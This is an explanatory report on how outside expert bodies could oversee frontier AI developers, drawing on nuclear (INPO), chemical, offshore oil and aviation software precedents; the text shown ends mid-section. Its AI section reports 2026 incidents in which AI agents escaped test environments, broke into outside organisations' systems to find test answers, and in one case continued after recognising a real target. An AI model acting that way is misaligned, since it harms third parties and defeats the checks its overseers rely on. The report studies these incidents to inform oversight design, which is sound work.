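# Independent expert bodies as overseers of how AI companies develop their systems

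## What outside experts could oversee at an AI company, and with what powers

Proposals for independent expert oversight of AI development call for specialists from outside an AI company to set or review how it builds its systems. The expert body could be a standing panel, a consortium of researchers, an auditing firm, or an industry-funded regulator. The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with a few others close behind.

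The proposal concerns development practices more than finished products. Anyone can try a released chatbot, but almost nobody outside the company can see the months of development before its release, when the company makes most of its important choices. Researchers choose what to train the model on, which behaviour to reward, which dangers to test for and what results would worry them. Security staff decide how to protect the trained model from theft and how tightly to isolate the computers used for tests. Managers decide when the company's own engineers may start working with the unreleased model and, eventually, whether to release it to the public.

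AI companies' internal use of their models is easy to overlook, but a model can do real work, with access to a company's computers, well before any outsider has heard of it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk.

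### The rules companies write for themselves

The main constraint on these choices today is the safety framework, a document the developer itself publishes, stating which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Twelve companies have published one since promising to at the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Six more made the same promise but had not published one as of the count in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

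The usual procedure has two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers. An internal team first tests whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, and staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

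Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much the twelve documents commit the companies to doing. They scored each document on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%.

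The 51% is more informative than the 18%. The researchers concede that a young industry will compare badly with nuclear power, but every provision behind the higher figure is already in some company's framework. The gap is widest in governance (who decides, who may object, who checks), where the best provisions together would earn 75% and the median company gets 20%. Still, promises are easy to make, particularly for a company whose models are not yet very dangerous, and on 24 of the 65 criteria the top score went to a company outside the leading five. The scores are also based on documents, so a careless company that promises a lot does better than a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI had also contributed to one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

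All twelve companies scored 0% on letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed off on a risk assessment, but judging the quality of the assessment would be outside the reviewer's remit.

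Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally, a change Anthropic explained publicly at length. Under the new policy, the company publishes redacted Risk Reports and aims to have independent outsiders review them. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors, the power to request these reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting.

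These documents have begun to carry legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release, and a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But under the California law, the company still writes the framework the state will judge it by, so its lawyers have a reason to avoid firm commitments, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

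### The break-ins of 2026

Demand for outside oversight rose sharply in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. One of the models was already on the market. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at release would not have covered it.

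Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised, at least a week after the trouble began, that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that a monitoring tool had raised an earlier alarm, on 27 June, and that on-call staff had decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of their environment.

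The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mostly blames a misconfigured test environment, but also reports that one older model continued after recognising that its target was real. Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards.

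Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate licensed private verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of these break-ins only because the companies decided to disclose them. That is a little too strong for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before, without knowing whose agent it was. The claim seems right for Anthropic, because no institution had the job of finding out if the company didn't look, or looked and kept quiet.

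The episode also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. Nolan reported that several outside experts believed the models might have crossed the "Critical" threshold, and that in late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that threshold until it had better controls, but no outsider had the authority to decide whether the models had reached it. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI made this decision alone, though it may have been the right one.

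OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But OpenAI limited the scope of their work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared this to an aircraft manufacturer restricting the inquiry into a crash. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which quoted him, argued for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

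Public authorities have also acted, but only after the event. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley sent it 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In early December the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

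### The information problem

The people who understand these systems best work for the companies that build them. The Frontier Model Forum defends internal assessment on the grounds that a developer's staff have "deep knowledge of their systems" and that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The Forum is an industry association and has an interest in saying so, but Freedman and Hadfield, who want much more outside control, agree that most safety expertise is inside the companies.

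They also write that technical talent is not what is missing, and name METR, other specialist groups and the big audit firms as places that have it. This is consistent with their previous point if we distinguish general skill from knowledge of a particular system. A good security engineer can learn to inspect an AI company, but she can't work out what happened in a training run if she can't read its records. Money and time can fix a shortage of skilled inspectors, but access depends on the company's consent or on legal compulsion.

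METR says that to investigate a misbehaving agent properly, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they would also test what happens when developers remove part of that data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Companies have reason to hesitate, because an investigation could embarrass them and each additional party with access is another target for thieves. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

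Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices a problem. OpenAI's staff saw the June alarm and let the test continue. Anthropic held records of its three break-ins for up to three months, then found all three within two days of starting to look. An outsider who knew far less than the staff could have helped there just by asking whether anyone had checked.

### Four powers and four design questions

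An expert body can advise a company, which is free to ignore the advice. It can set standards for all developers, usually without examining any particular model. It can review a company's work and perhaps certify it. An audit is a review in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, not the company itself. An expert body can also have the power to block, meaning that the company may not proceed without its consent. These powers can overlap in practice. For example, if insurers or large customers insist on a certificate, an auditor who withholds it has something close to a veto.

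The value of these powers depends on who appoints the experts, who pays them, what they may see, and who enforces their conclusions. A company can choose lenient reviewers if it appoints them, and can decline to rehire them if it pays them directly. Funding can also come from government or from a levy on the whole industry, as American brokerage firms fund the self-regulatory organization that polices them. The experts may see only published documents, or they may also have access to the models, internal records and staff. Enforcement may depend only on bad publicity, or there may be a government backstop, a public authority that can step in with legal force when a company ignores the private overseer.

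How overseers are appointed and paid most directly affects the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Career ties can also lead to capture. When a handful of companies employ most of the experts, many qualified reviewers will be former employees of the firms they review, or will hope to work there.

### One decision under each power

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that programs much better than its predecessor. Outside testers need three more weeks, but the engineers want to start using the model on Monday as a coding agent, with permission to read and change the company's own software. Customers won't have access to it, so oversight that applies only at public release would not cover this use.

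An adviser could read the internal test results over the weekend and recommend starting with one team and giving the agent no passwords and no access to the systems that train other models. The company might well agree, since good advice is useful to it. If it did not, the engineers would still get their agent on Monday, and the adviser's only remaining option would be to publish the disagreement, if the terms of the appointment allowed that.

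A standard-setter would have written a rule beforehand, perhaps that no untested model may change important software unless a person approves each change and a separate system records everything the agent does. The engineers would know on Friday what they had to build. But the standard-setter would have written the rule with last year's models in mind, and would not be on site to see whether anyone followed it.

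An auditor could check that. She might discover that the recording system was switched off on some machines, or that staff approved hundreds of changes an hour without reading them. But an annual audit would probably review this decision months later, and a review tied to public release might miss it altogether. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic risk assessment of a whole company over assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed, and an audit done that way would at least cover internal use. If she finds a breach, what happens next depends on whether anyone with authority backs her report.

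A body with blocking power could keep the agent switched off until the tests were done, or allow the restricted version in the meantime. It is the only one of the four that can stop the engineers on Monday against the company's wishes, and its mistakes do the most harm. It could refuse a harmless model, so that the developer loses three weeks to its rivals, or approve a dangerous one and let the company point to the approval afterwards. To make an informed decision, the body would need to learn of the plan before Monday and see more than the company's own summary of its tests.

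## Nuclear power: peer inspection by the industry's own institute

American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants for more than four decades. They began after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated it wanted stricter government rules, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

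The utilities had a selfish reason to care about each other's plants, since another bad accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO's early years, takes its title from this motive and draws on well over a hundred interviews. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, argues that INPO emerged partly for this reason.

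INPO's structure appears to leave it open to capture by the industry it inspects. Its board consists mostly of utility chief executives, who elect its president and approve its budget. Its funding, about $110 million a year, comes mainly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member runs. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry can only advise. But the funding lets INPO pay salaries comparable to the industry's, and it also borrows staff from its members, so it has avoided the government's usual difficulty in hiring inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

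### How an inspection works

The 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, gives the clearest step-by-step account of an inspection. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant, then two weeks on site. About a third are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities just for that visit.

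On site, the team mostly watches people work, including control-room crews handling simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, starting up or shutting down a reactor. It also looks at how the plant trains its staff, maintains its equipment and corrects its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want staff to focus on ticking boxes. The team then spends a week writing its report, and perhaps another going over it with INPO's president. The plant responds with a list of planned fixes, and INPO closely monitors whether the weaker plants carry them out.

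Full reviews have become less frequent since 2021, when INPO began alternating them with smaller visits. Each plant now gets one or the other about every two years. Between visits, INPO staff monitor operating data from every plant for early signs of decline.

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At the time of the oil spill report, about 40% of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50% were 2s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

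The public doesn't see these grades, but at an annual conference INPO's president gathers the utility chief executives in a private room and tells them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. The other executives may also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant, since its problems could become theirs.

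INPO's grades also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer for damage to the plants themselves, charges less to sites with top ratings. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss dropping such a utility, though no utility had ever left INPO.

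The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has modest formal powers. If a utility ignores it, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can legally order a reactor to shut down. NRC inspectors check whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO judges them against a higher standard. If INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal rule, it must make sure the NRC knows.

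The arrangement tempts the regulator to rely on the private body. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had sometimes decided not to send out a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, was much harsher. Its title came from an NRC official's complaint that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself.

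### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's influence is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The utility's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the utility's chief executive. They returned a year later, which was earlier than normal. They found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent another team. In late 1986 the grade improved to a 4. The plant kept operating during this period. Pate described its managers as defensive throughout.

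On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It learned this from General Electric engineers, not from INPO. The utility had hired the engineers to make the shifts more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to managers without success. People the utility later interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

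According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, the shutdown came about 15 months after the inspection that led to that grade, and it required whistleblowers and a federal order. The government had also missed warnings. In 1985, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMI-Alert.

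INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The utility blamed the operators, while INPO insisted that senior management was responsible. When the utility refused to let INPO read its internal investigation, Pate telephoned and argued that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Three days later an INPO manager saw the files and found that the misconduct was worse than the utility had admitted. In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and he asked the utility to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned the next month and the chairman retired in April. TMI-Alert attributes the chairman's departure directly to INPO's criticism.

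The Deepwater Horizon commission treats this as the moment when INPO earned its stature. That seems right, but INPO succeeded against executives whose reactors were already shut down and losing money. The NRC's chairman had publicly scolded the executives in September 1987 and said the reactors would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The NRC later wrote that the utility responded comprehensively only after "considerable prodding" from the agency and other outside organisations. INPO had been right about the management for more than two years, but it needed the government's order to make the utility act.

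### How much safer plants became, and why

American reactors have run far better since INPO's founding. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. INPO uses a related measure, the capability factor, which doesn't count losses outside a plant's control. The median was about 91 to 92% between 2007 and 2014, according to slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, and above 93% at the end of 2024. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their all-time lows.

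Emergency shutdowns, or scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level, but admits that this is proving difficult.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every utility joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. A badly run plant tends to break down often, but a plant can run smoothly for years while nobody notices the risk of a rare, serious accident.

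Over the same period, the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and in the 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a strong reason to keep their reactors running. In an undated speech, a leading NRC official credited market forces with "dramatic improvements" in how companies managed their plants. The timing gives the market explanation some support, since output rose about twice as much in the 1990s as in INPO's first decade. INPO's supporters could reply that changing how an industry works takes ten years.

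The industry doesn't give INPO all the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, also lists the utilities' own safety culture, a strong NRC and the agency's shift in focus towards the biggest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that the utilities' teams deserve most of the credit. INPO probably helped a good deal, but nobody has been able to measure reliably how much.

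### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had developed over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

Part of the explanation is that the damage was hard to see, but many engineers in the industry also believed that boric acid would dry out on a hot reactor lid and do little harm. Inspectors from other utilities are likely to share a mistaken belief of this kind, however independent they are of the plant's managers. In 2003, INPO started a programme of visits that dealt with leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems. This was a sensible response, but it came only after the industry had learned of the danger from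 actual damage.

### Secret grades

People living near a nuclear plant can't find out its INPO grade. The secrecy can continue even during a crisis. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor had to order Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files about the Peach Bottom plant, and the utility appealed. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether INPO's grades predict trouble.

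INPO replies that its inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who would say less if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is a convincing reason to keep interviews and detailed findings confidential, but a weaker one for withholding the grade itself. Publishing grades could still make inspectors more lenient if a grade of 4 would lower a company's share price.

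The secrecy is tolerable because the NRC carries out its own inspections and publishes the results, so the public doesn't have to rely on INPO's word alone. That protection may be getting weaker, because the NRC plans to reduce its inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the agency's changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC does less because INPO already does so much, INPO's secrecy will be harder to defend.

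### Weaker versions in chemicals and offshore oil

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies promised to follow shared codes on safety, health and pollution. For years the American trade association did not require outside inspections or punish members that fell short.

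In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results using the toxic emissions that some 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. After allowing for differences such as size and type of business, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

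Later studies of individual plants by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had mixed results. In one, they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants. Both could be true, because an explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while a gradual rise in one plant's emissions may go unnoticed outside the neighbourhood. If that explains the difference, companies police each other mainly on failures that would harm the whole industry's reputation.

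The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover. It can also expel members, but the Deepwater Horizon commission cites research suggesting that informal pressure from executives at leading firms has mattered more than the threat of expulsion.

In offshore oil, the main problem was that the industry's chief lobbyist, the American Petroleum Institute (API), also wrote its safety standards. API had technical expertise, and the government often turned its recommended practices into regulations. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards were increasingly a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

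After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the commission that investigated the accident advised the industry to supplement regulation with a self-policing body like INPO (summarised in Morse, *BP Deepwater Horizon*). In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits auditors and collects safety data from its members. But it placed the centre inside API, which the commission had just criticised for being both the industry's lobbyist and its standard-setter. INPO, by contrast, does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, because that could make its judgments look less objective.

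### The counterparts in AI

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses, but it doesn't grade members or send inspectors to their offices.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researchers Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew eight lessons for such a body from aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety because they draw on the companies' own expertise and resources. However, they chose two industries where cooperation had worked well alongside a strong government regulator. Experience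 in chemicals and offshore oil suggests that an industry body can have plenty of expertise and still achieve little.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes a more detailed design, a hypothetical consortium that would certify how well developers protect their models from theft and tampering. A developer would register its model and assess itself, and then an accredited outside auditor would check the assessment. A consortium committee would decide whether to certify the developer and would publish the result. A company that fell short would get a deadline to fix the problem, and could publicly lose its certificate if it missed the deadline. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to be bound by the rules.

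This design is more open than INPO, since anyone could look up who had passed, but its incentives are much weaker. Mitch and colleagues rate the model "medium-low" for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. A developer could stay out, so the consortium would be tempted to keep its standards low enough to attract members. They also found that industry-led systems for the electricity grid and payment cards still depend on powers authorised by government. Still, they see an advantage in industry leadership, because companies that help write the rules may take them more seriously and keep them up to date.

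### Whether INPO's conditions hold for AI

AI developers are much less affected by each other's failures than nuclear utilities were. No law makes Google help pay if an OpenAI agent breaks into someone's computers. A utility in 1980 could hardly take customers from the owner of Three Mile Island, because most utilities had their own territories. An AI company can gain customers from a rival's scandal, and may even welcome it. A large enough disaster would probably hurt all AI companies, but the utilities that founded INPO had already been through Three Mile Island.

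Legislators could create a financial tie by requiring developers to insure each other. But Reddy points out that insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and that it may be hard to prove a model caused a particular harm if several people acted between its answer and the damage.

The small number of companies is a more promising similarity. INPO has 22 members, and only about five companies lead in frontier AI, so their chief executives could easily meet in private. But INPO's recent experience shows how newcomers can weaken such a body. Of nine companies in a government programme for new types of reactor, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026, according to Camacho. An adviser to another company said it was too early to commit fully to a system built around larger reactors. An AI start-up could make the same argument, and a developer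 abroad could ignore an American body altogether.

AI also has fewer agreed standards than nuclear power. INPO and its international partner have written criteria for 15 areas of plant operation, and reactors change slowly enough for those criteria to stay useful. RAND's researchers compared 126 measures for protecting AI models with existing official standards and found that several had no formal standard. There is even less agreement on how to tell whether a model is safe. But many of the practices that matter are fairly ordinary, such as controlling who can access the training systems and responding to alarms. Engineers from another company could have judged OpenAI's handling of its June 2026 alarm without agreeing on a theory of AI safety.

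Trade secrets may be the hardest problem. In 2025 INPO expected its industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments, many of them inside other companies' plants. It is difficult to imagine Google sending an engineer to spend two weeks inside Anthropic, where she might learn training methods that were expensive to develop. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may share or agree on. An AI version would probably need permanent inspectors with no current employer in the industry, and could start with security, monitoring and internal use rather than training methods. With permanent inspectors, it would lose some of the benefit of INPO's visits, because borrowed engineers take good ideas back to their own companies.

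Even with all this in place, American AI developers would still have no equivalent of the NRC, a federal regulator with its own inspectors and the power to shut down an unsafe operation. That power finally moved Philadelphia Electric to act. Without such a regulator, an AI institute might deliver an accurate report to a chief executive who doesn't want to hear it, as INPO did in 1986.

AI companies could copy INPO's system for learning from accidents sooner than any other part of its work. Members report events to INPO, the most urgent within six working days, and INPO looks for lessons that apply elsewhere. Every plant must act on the recommendations in INPO's most serious warnings, and inspectors later check whether it did. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins only because OpenAI had chosen to disclose its own. Under a system like INPO's, one company's report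 could have obliged every developer to search, without requiring any of them to reveal how they train their models.

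## Aviation software: a development standard written by committee

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations judges how well a company runs a reactor. Aviation regulators go further and oversee how engineers build the product. A company that writes software for an airliner normally follows the standard DO-178C, which covers its plans, requirements, code, tests and records. This standard is the closest precedent for outsiders prescribing how an AI company should develop its systems.

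RTCA, an American non-profit that writes technical standards for aviation, published DO-178C in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same standard weeks later as ED-12C. A joint committee of the two organisations wrote it, and its members came from manufacturers, regulators and specialist firms. People from the same mix of organisations wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which explains the hardest testing rule in the previous edition. They worked for NASA, Boeing, the electronics maker Rockwell Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

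Manufacturers helped write the rules that bind them, much as oil companies did through the American Petroleum Institute. But regulators' engineers also sat on the committee, and the standard counts towards certification only because governments accept it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the safety regulations. A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow every part that applies. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European equivalent, requires any alternative to be equally safe and approved by the regulator.

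This arrangement leaves the technical detail to specialists and the final decision to government. The company submits its plans and a summary of the results to the FAA, and must produce its other development records if the agency asks.

### Five levels of strictness

The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers assign the software a level from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, which are results the company must support with evidence.

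| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
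| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

A company must meet all the objectives for its level, so excellent work on one can't make up for missing another. Although outsiders wrote the standard, most of the people who apply it work for the company. A check counts as independent if anyone other than the code's author does it, even a colleague. At Levels C and D, the independent checks cover only quality assurance, such as whether the team followed its own plans.

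### From requirement to code to test

The rules govern how companies develop software because nobody has found a reliable way to measure the quality of a finished program. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that the statistical methods that work for physical parts don't work for software, and that engineers can't add quality by testing at the end.

Development starts with a high-level requirement, for example that an alarm must sound when the plane is low and its wheels are up. Engineers break it down into requirements detailed enough to program from. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement.

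Testers write their tests from the requirements. If they took the right answers from the code, they might accept whatever the program already does as correct. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If the tests missed some of it, the team has to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code does something nobody asked for. The standard requires both steps because testing the intended functions can't reliably reveal unintended ones.

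### Four tests instead of eight

Level A software must also pass a check called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the alarm should sound if the plane is low and its wheels are up, or if the pilot presses a test button. If we call the three conditions A, B and C, the rule is "(A and B) or C". Each condition can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. MC/DC requires only enough tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself, and four will do:

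| Test | A: plane is low | B: wheels are up | C: button pressed | Alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | False | True | True | Yes |

The alarm sounds in test 1 but not in test 2, which differs from test 1 only in the plane's height, or in test 3, which differs from test 1 only in the wheels. It sounds in test 4, which differs from test 2 only in the button. Testers have to try the button when the alarm would otherwise be silent, because pressing it makes no difference when the alarm is already sounding.

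In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under MC/DC, against 2ⁿ to cover every combination. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while covering every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five airborne systems from 1995. Four-fifths had a single condition, and two expressions had 36 or more.

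MC/DC doesn't prove that the code is right. If a programmer wrote the alarm rule as "B and (A or C)" by mistake, all four tests would still give the expected answers and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, but the button would do nothing when the wheels were down. Testing the button with the wheels down and the plane low would have caught the mistake, so the method still relies on people choosing good tests. MC/DC is also expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

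### Employees who certify for the government

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Congress first allowed the government to delegate such work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule expanded delegation to whole organisations. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. More than 1,000 people in its delegated unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. For software, the FAA can even skip routine contact with the developer, who then meets the objectives for that contact by producing the required documents.

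Boeing pays these employees, but when they do delegated work, the law treats them as separate from the company and they must follow FAA policy. Delegation addresses the information problem by using reviewers who already know the product and can talk to its designers, but their careers still depend on the company whose work they may have to reject.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. Larger engines had changed how the plane handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not regain control.

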